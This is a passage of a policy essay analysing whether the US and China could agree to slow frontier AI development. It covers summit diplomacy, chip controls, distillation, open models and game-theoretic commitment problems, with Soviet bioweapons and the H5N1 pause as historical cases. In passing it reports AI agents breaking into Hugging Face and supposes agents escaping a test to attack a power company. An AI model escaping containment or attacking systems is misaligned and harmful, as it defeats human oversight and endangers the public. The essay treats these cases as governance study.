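David Sacks argues that slowing down only lets adversaries who don't share those safety concerns catch up, Berkowitz reports. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says American labs must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Democrats have made similar arguments. Lawfare quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

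Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in different areas, such as benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, or the use of AI in factories and schools. Bauschard wants to know whether an advantage works outside a test, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

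He also points out that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units. McDonald and Burrows similarly argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that deploying AI widely matters far more than having the most powerful model.

If Bauschard is right, Amodei's limit is too strict. American companies that fell a month behind on general benchmarks could resume work and catch up, and meanwhile the United States would still have its army, its factories and its existing AI. Negotiators would do better to watch particular abilities, especially cyberattack, where falling behind could quickly do harm.

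Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to keep some lead anyway. If AI made a Chinese project's research ten times as fast, a one-month head start could equal ten months of progress at today's speed, and the United States might have no time to respond. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. But this argument also supports a slowdown, because both countries would have more time to respond if neither let AI research run that fast.

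A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A slowdown that everyone could observe would give them less reason to act.

### What China's government and scholars have said

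In public, Xi Jinping has been more open to common rules than Donald Trump. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi had also stressed human control in Washington in September, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

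Xi's call for coordination was not an offer to limit how fast Chinese companies improve their models. A government can favour human control of AI and still want its companies to catch up.

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, examines Anthropic's June proposal in detail. They read the proposal as requiring both the United States and China to take part, but think no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. They also doubt that negotiators could keep up, since developers might produce several generations of models before anyone signed an agreement. In their view, a pause also could not cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups working on AI.

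The Fudan researchers are suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The company published its proposal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and released stronger models five days after the proposal. The researchers also note that it works closely with American security agencies, citing a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, where they helped it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's two limits on military use concern mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the researchers think these mainly protect people in the United States.

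That complaint is fair, because a Chinese reader has little reason to trust a pause designed by a company that helps US intelligence agencies. The researchers also mention that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put advanced AI on classified military networks. China and the United States could hardly expect to inspect each other's classified networks.

They object that companies cannot bring about a slowdown unless states enforce it, and that a proposal from companies alone could become a tool of rivalry. They do not conclude that a slowdown would be undesirable. An offer from the US government would answer part of their objection, but to be convincing it would still have to limit American military projects.

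Some Americans distrust China's motives just as much. Goldstein thinks Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. He may be right, but because China is behind, it has a selfish reason to join an agreement, provided that the agreement restrains American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

China also has reason to fear losing control of AI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) reported that China and the United States had both expressed concern about the technology's risks. A group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could attack Chinese systems as easily as American ones, whoever had built it. China's ruling party, which works hard to control information and political organisation, would also have a lot to lose from software nobody could control. Its leaders may still think the danger is distant, or that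 American companies will face it first.

Chinese developers have made no conditional offer like Anthropic's. Their announcements are about how close they are to the leading models. Alibaba, for example, said its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. A developer that is close behind has less to gain from a common slowdown than the leader, because it would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

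### The September summit and what followed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the May meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. US and Chinese officials held talks on AI before the September summit. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described those talks as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

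At the Washington summit, the US and China established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by the end of November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and China's State Council that describe the AI decisions in nearly identical terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

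Neither decision slows anyone down, but the incident channel, or hotline, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it.

Two months later, officials still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. But a government can only pass on what its companies report. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and the public learned of the Hugging Face breach 19 days later, on 16 July. Unless developers have to inform their own governments within hours, warnings sent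 through the channel could be just as late.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is a useful limit on how armies use AI, but it leaves developers free to build more capable models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence but didn't go into what the word means, and a treaty limiting superintelligence would first have to define it.

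Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they wanted to build on the hotline, they could name the officials who will answer it and define the incidents that require a call, neither of which would slow AI development in either country.

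### Are chip controls a lever or an obstacle?

American export controls leave China with much less computing power. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, so the gap in the computing power they use is smaller.

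Anthropic wants to keep these controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In its policy paper on the rivalry, Anthropic argues that America's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage. The controls could also lengthen the slowdown Amodei would accept without China's participation.

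Chip controls that help the United States slow down alone can also make it harder to agree on a slowdown with China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi had been promoting cooperation on AI before the meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. Chinese leaders could see an American proposal to limit training as another attempt to keep China behind.

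The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls if China accepted limits and inspections, but this offer would appeal to China less than it used to. The most advanced chip China is allowed to buy is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China will accept worse chips to avoid depending on America, Washington might have to offer something better than the H200, which American security officials would be reluctant to do.

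How an agreement limited computing power would also affect the two countries differently. Suppose American companies had 25 times as much computing power for research as Chinese companies. If every company halved its research computing, the ratio would still be 25 to one. An absolute cap just above the Chinese level would leave the two sides almost equal. China would presumably prefer the absolute cap and the United States the proportional cut, so negotiators would need a compromise. They could, for example, start with a proportional cut and let the ratio narrow slowly while both sides complied.

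### The dispute over distillation

The Decoder reports that Anthropic, in its policy paper, also blames systematic distillation for keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. DW suggests that accusations of intellectual property theft could still worsen relations between the US and China.

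The effect of a crackdown depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones. If distillation explains most of their recent progress, American companies could protect much of their lead by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect those answers. If China's own research matters more, a crackdown would gain less time and still make negotiations harder.

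Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic has already banned companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they are majority-owned by groups based in China. Such bans are hard to enforce because a buyer can use a foreign intermediary. A company can protect a model much better by keeping it for internal use, so Anthropic's decision to hold back general release of new models may also slow its Chinese rivals.

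If legislators wrote it carelessly, Amodei's proposed waiting period could slow the company that built a model while leaving its rivals free to use it. This could happen if an American developer sold a new model to the public while still waiting to use it in its own research. A Chinese company could then distil the model or use it for research at once. Legislators could avoid this by delaying public release until the wait was over.

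A deal could also cover distillation. China might agree to stop its companies from copying American models this way in return for legal access to some chips or services. American companies could partly check compliance themselves by watching for suspicious patterns in customers' requests, so this would require less trust in China than a promise not to carry out hidden training runs.

### Openly released models and third countries

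Chinese companies have released dozens of open models, partly in response to American restrictions on high-end chips, as DW explains. These models are also cheap. Moonshot priced K3 well below the American models it was challenging, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). An American company that slowed down could lose customers to such models even if every American rival slowed too.

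AISI warns that once a model's weights are published, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Since November, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run K3.1 Pro, which has about the same cyber skills as Anthropic's Mythos 5. An agreement signed now could limit later models but would not take K3.1 Pro out of use.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will become available without a company's protections. A slowdown by closed developers alone would shorten this notice. If open models were five months behind and the leaders worked at half speed, open models would catch up after ten months. The world would still face fewer new dangers than if the leaders had continued at full speed, but defenders would have less time to prepare for each.

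Open models also let a company in a country that has not signed an agreement start from a Chinese model and improve it with further training, without paying for its own pretraining. The company would probably need better chips or new ideas to overtake the leaders, so it threatens an agreement less than China does. But it could still produce a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

Third countries also matter because they host data centres. A Chinese or American company that accepted limits at home could rent computing power abroad. The United States is already trying to restrict Chinese access to these data centres. Under a joint agreement, both governments would need host countries to report large customers and admit inspectors.

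China may be reluctant to give up open releases, which have won its companies users despite their shortage of chips. It would give up less under a narrower rule. Before publishing a frontier model's weights, a developer would let Chinese and American institutes test the model's cyber abilities, and would wait if the tests found abilities that defenders were not ready for. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a month before publishing the weights, which shows that a developer can sell a model while holding its weights back.

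## Which commitment problems would remain after everyone had signed?

Even if China, the United States and every frontier developer signed an agreement to slow down and meant to keep it, some of them could have good reasons to break it a year later. This is a commitment problem, in which all the parties would gain from a deal but cannot trust one another, or themselves, to keep it.

### Why states break deals that benefit them all

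Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each about what it could expect from fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons they may fail to reach one: states hide their real strength and resolve to get better terms, and sometimes they cannot credibly promise to keep to those terms.

He illustrates the problem of promises with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

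A fast shift in power can also ruin a deal. In a simple example of Fearon's model, two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year. Both give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, so holding the territory forever is worth 10. The rising state would win a war 50% of the time now, but 80% of the time from next year. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 1.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can offer it the whole territory this year, worth 1. But from next year the rising state will be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of the territory, and the remaining tenth is worth only 0.9 today. Waiting gives the declining state at most 1.9, so it fights. An equal split that lasted forever would give it 5 and spare both states the cost of war, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep that split once it is stronger.

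AI could shift power this quickly if one country's systems began to improve themselves. Anthropic wrote in June that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

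Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. The leader in AI could similarly share models or computing power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests research on narrower commitments, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty, but notes that countries cannot yet prove to each other what their AI systems will do.

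A concession that makes the other side stronger can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. American officials could object to relaxing chip controls on the same grounds, since China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Renting China computing power in American data centres would be a safer concession, because the United States could cut off access.

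Fearon doesn't think such problems make war inevitable. Even in July 1914, he finds no leaders who reasoned that one side would attack whatever they agreed. A large advantage from striking first more often reduces the number of deals that both sides would keep than eliminates them all, and having fewer such deals makes other disputes more dangerous. An agreement on AI could likewise survive some temptation to cheat, if the temptation was small enough.

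### How soon must cheating come to light?

AI developers and governments deal with each other month after month, so they can punish cheating later. As before, each developer's payoff per round is *a* when all slow down, *b* when all race, and *d* when it races while the others slow. It gives the next round a weight of *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose its rivals discover cheating after *k* rounds and everyone then races permanently.

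A developer that keeps the deal gets a total of a/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets d for k rounds and b in every round after that, for a total of (d(1 − δᵏ) + bδᵏ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (d − a)/(d − b).

With a = 10, b = 4 and d = 12, the right-hand side is 2/8, or 0.25. If a secret lead is worth more, with d = 40, the right-hand side rises to 30/36, or 0.83. The table also shows the size of deposit that would make cheating unprofitable if a developer forfeited it on discovery, when d = 40 and δ = 0.9. With that weight on the future, keeping the deal forever is worth 100.

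| Rounds before discovery (k) | δ needed if d = 12 | δ needed if d = 40 | Deposit needed if d = 40 and δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | None |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 52 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 97 |

A small deposit is enough to deter cheating if inspectors find it within two rounds, but if they need four, the deposit must be worth almost as much as the whole deal. Spending money on faster detection would therefore often deter cheating more than requiring a larger deposit.

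With monthly rounds and δ = 0.95, inspectors would have 27 months to find the cheating if d = 12, but only about three and a half months if d = 40. Even 0.95 may be optimistic, because δ also includes the chance that the agreement ends for some unrelated reason. A 5% monthly risk of a diplomatic crisis that ends the deal would lower δ to 0.95 for a perfectly patient party.

The parties could also reduce d by slowing in stages. If cheating during one stage were worth 13 instead of 40, and took four rounds to discover, δ would need to be 0.76 instead of 0.96. But this works only if a developer can't win the whole prize by cheating in an early stage. Slowing in stages therefore suits promises about testing and release better than a ban on secret training, since a hidden training run could be decisive in any stage.

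The calculation assumes that a cheater falls back to b once its rivals discover the cheating. If its lead were permanent, it might get 11 in every later round, more than the 10 it would have got by keeping the deal. It would then gain by cheating however patient it was. This is the gunslingers' problem, and only preventing the secret gain or detecting it early would help.

The model also leaves out false alarms, any one of which would end the agreement for good. Even when it is stable for everyone to slow down, it is also stable for everyone to race, so the formula shows when cooperation can last but not whether the parties will start cooperating.

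### A pause becomes harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that every round is alike. It models a pause by a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, but that work no longer helps once the follower has caught up. The follower would therefore need 12 months of secret work to reach a leader that had stopped.

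The time a secret programme would need to catch up with the leader shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep acquiring chips and their computing power doubles every six months. If both countries had honoured the pause for a year, a secret programme would then catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would take 5.7 months. The leader would have less and less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

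Inspectors must therefore work faster as the pause continues, which costs more. Until about month 19 in Gan's main example, each country would rather pay for the inspections than race. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement would last only until month 11. Halving the cost of inspections would extend it to almost month 32. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the window would shrink in any pause that let chips accumulate.

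Countries that are equally advanced in AI have a harder commitment problem. In the model, their agreement lasts about 12 months if a 12-month lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive and inspections cost the same, the agreement cannot begin.

Making cooperation more valuable can extend the agreement. If the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify it, Gan's agreement lasts until about month 25 instead of 19. The parties could also limit how many new chips they install during a pause. This would address the cause directly but require a much larger sacrifice from chip companies and their customers.

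Inspections that are good enough to deter cheating may still offer weak protection against a country that cheats anyway. At the start of Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. At that level, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success, and a cautious government would probably want a much better chance of catching it.

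### Progress stored up during a pause

Developers can obey a ban on training and still prepare for its end. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. The group warns that companies could generate and store training data in advance, while their staff continued to find ways of running models more efficiently. When the pause ended, they could use all of this at once.

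Developers would also have more chips when a pause ended than when it began. Goldstein reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has more than quadrupled each year since 2022. In Gan's model, progress that would have taken 18 months at the start of a pause takes 11.2 months after a one-year pause. A one-year pause therefore delays the final result by only about five months, and a two-year pause delays it by 12.5 months.

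A year-long pause can be worthwhile even if developers later make up much of the lost progress, because safety researchers still get the whole year. But while developers caught up, AI would improve faster than before the pause, which could leave people less time to react to each new model.

The best remedy is to limit the speed of the restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that spends a year on safety research, then uses only as much computing power for capabilities research as it would have used without the pause. The lab uses its spare chips to serve customers. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, this reduces the chance to 15%. If the lab instead returns to using its full share of computing power for research after a similar pause, the chance is 20%, so most of the benefit in this scenario comes from the pause itself.

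Auditors could check how many chips a company used for research after the pause, but not how many good ideas its researchers had saved. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish most of their safety code and results, so that a company that used safety work to improve capabilities would have to share the gains with its rivals. This would make cheating less rewarding, but everyone might then resume with better methods.

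### Developers who arrive later

When leaders slow down, others have time to catch up. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. Some of these might be companies founded after the leaders signed, perhaps by their former researchers.

A breach also becomes more likely as more members join. If each member independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three members and 60% with ten.

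The agreement should therefore apply to any developer that reaches a set level of computing power or capability, and governments should write this into national law. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect that the United States and China together could bring the remaining developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

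Getting every leading developer to sign is plausible while advanced chips come from a few suppliers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination will get harder if AI development spreads to more countries. Falling training costs would also add new developers within each country. New entrants are a minor threat to a six-month slowdown, but they could undo one meant to last ten years.

### Who decides when to resume?

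A leader may want to end a pause earlier than a follower does. In Gan's model, the leader's protection against a secret programme weakens every month, even if both sides comply, while the follower can wait as its chips accumulate. Each side might describe its preferred timing as a judgement about safety.

Parties can also disagree in good faith about how long to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would probably wait longer on the same evidence.

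*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that avoids some of these disputes, because each pause ends once developers have dealt with the dangerous capability that caused it. This rule is sensible for one identifiable danger but harder to apply when the parties have slowed because AI in general is advancing too fast.

The agreement also needs a default for when the parties cannot agree on whether to keep the limits. Any party can end the slowdown if renewing the limits requires unanimous consent, or prolong it if lifting them does. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, schedules a restart after five years. But according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment.

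Even if the parties agreed on pass marks in advance, the outside panel applying them might be unable to decide whether they had been met. In that case, the limits could loosen by one small step on a fixed date, and the panel would then test again. This compromise would prevent any party from blocking all progress or restarting at full speed on its own. The parties would still have to agree on the panel's members, and an open question about safety could become a fight over who sits on it.

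### New governments, owners and managers

Safety cooperation may have to last for years or decades, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes, but one administration can negotiate standards and the next can abandon them. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than three years after the previous president had concluded it. If Trump and Xi signed a slowdown agreement in 2027, the United States would have a new president by January 2029.

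Congress could make a reversal harder by putting the limits into law, because a new president could not repeal it alone. China would then have more reason to trust the American promise. But a president could still enforce the law weakly, and a later Congress could repeal it. China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders can also change policy, and with less public warning.

A company can abandon a commitment even if its leadership stays the same, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped the central promise of its safety policy under the same chief executive. After a sale or merger, the buyer might not feel bound by what the previous managers had promised. Governments could attach the limits to a licence for the data centres and the models, so that anyone who bought them would inherit the obligations. A licence would not stop researchers from leaving with what they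 knew, although a rule that covered every frontier developer would also cover their next employer.

### Leaving the agreement

Governments rarely sign arms agreements they can never leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

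A similar clause in an AI agreement could let a developer or state prepare in secret, then leave when it would gain most. The best protection is to keep the limits and inspections in force during the notice period while letting the other parties get ready to restart, and to make that period longer than they need to get ready. In Gan's example, even a delay of one or two months in restarting shortens the agreement considerably.

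The technology that enforces an agreement could slow the response to cheating. Some proposals rely on chips that block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country might secretly learn to defeat the restrictions on its own chips. After discovering this, its rival might need time to unlock its own chips, and the cheater could use that time to increase its lead. If the chips only reported how they were being used, the rival could respond at once.

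An exit clause cannot hold a determined party to the agreement, but it may give that party an alternative to cheating in secret. Open withdrawal is much less dangerous because everyone knows when it happened. Very harsh exit terms could therefore make secret cheating more attractive, or keep countries from signing at all.

### Would anyone punish a useful partner?

The repeated game assumes that the other parties will race after they discover cheating. They may prefer to forgive the cheater, because racing would hurt them too. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not leave it until 2019. A government might be equally slow to punish an AI company whose models its own security agencies used.

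The threat to resume racing is especially weak if the parties believe that a race could kill everyone. In one version of Gan's model, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep pausing than restart, even if it caught the follower cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Until then, the follower has no reason to fear a response, so the agreement cannot begin safely when the parties need it most.

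*The Closing Window* argues for more optimism because leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That seems right for sanctions and inspections, but it is less convincing when the punishment is to restart the dangerous development.

A temporary punishment, in which the parties race for a while and then return to slowing, would be easier to believe. In the repeated game with d = 40 and δ = 0.95, six months of racing is enough to deter cheating if the parties discover it after one month. If discovery takes three months, they need to race for 35 months, after which there might be no agreement left to restore.

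Penalties that don't require anyone to race would be better. The parties could specify them in advance and have them begin automatically, so that no government had to start a new dispute with an important partner. A court or regulator could take a company's deposit if it broke the agreement. The United States and China would have more trouble finding someone they both trusted to hold their deposits, particularly since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022. Each could instead pledge something the other already controlled, such as computing power rented from the other, which it would lose after a proven breach.

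### What the Soviet bioweapons programme shows

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, but by the time it took effect in 1975, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a huge weapons programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation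 in 1992.

Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet no senior scientist defected for 14 years. Inspectors should therefore not rely much on whistleblowers in a country that can watch its scientists closely and punish their families. The estimate that 200 people would probably expose a secret AI project within a year assumed that each had a 1% chance of reporting it, which may be far too high in such a country.

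Inspections of American laboratories might also have reduced the Soviet wish to cheat by removing one excuse for continuing. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was running a secret programme too, but President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without giving visitors access to the main Russian military laboratories. An AI agreement would need to include access to military data centres from the beginning, because a country with something to hide has little reason to grant access later.

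The Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet violation partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. The secret programme was dangerous, but it did not let the Soviet Union dominate its rivals. If a country trained AI in secret for 14 years while others paused, the others would probably have no way to recover.

### Why the bird flu pause held

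In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an accident or an attack with such a virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks.

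The pause lasted about a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had decided how the work could proceed safely, and said that colleagues in countries without such rules, including the United States, should continue to wait. The pause was lifted in stages, but the people who decided when to end it wanted to do the experiments.

No breach by a signatory became public, although there were no special inspections. Few laboratories could do the work, and the researchers knew one another. They also had little to gain from a secret experiment, because scientists make their names by publishing. In the repeated game, d was low, and cheating would usually have come to light when the cheater tried to benefit from it. An AI developer, however, can benefit from a discovery for months without publishing it.

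Knowledge spread even during this pause, because both teams published their earlier results in mid-2012. An AI agreement that covered only new training runs would similarly let companies publish, or use privately, whatever they had already learned.

| Remedy | Soviet bioweapons | H5N1 research | Likely value for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged steps | None; the ban applied in full from the start | A short pause, then a restart country by country | Good for a restart; weaker against a secret run that could be decisive |
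| Deposits | Nothing to forfeit automatically | No formal deposit, but researchers risked their reputations | Useful for companies if inspectors find breaches quickly; hard to arrange between states |
| Mutual inspection | None until the 1990s, and then without the main military sites | Little need, with few laboratories and published results | Essential, including at military sites |
| Control of supplies | Weak, because much of the equipment had civilian uses | Strong, because public bodies paid for much of the research | Strong against new projects, slower against existing ones |

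Research funders could withhold money from flu laboratories, much as chip suppliers can withhold chips from AI developers. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in December 2017. It could do this without proving that any scientist had broken a promise.

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would work more slowly than cutting off a laboratory's grant, because the country could keep using the chips it already had. If its computing power would otherwise have quadrupled each year, it would still have 71% of what it would have had without the cut-off after three months, and 25% after a year. A cheater that needed only a few more months to gain a decisive lead might accept that loss. To stop it sooner, the other parties would need a way to disable or seize its existing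 chips, and few governments would agree to that in advance.
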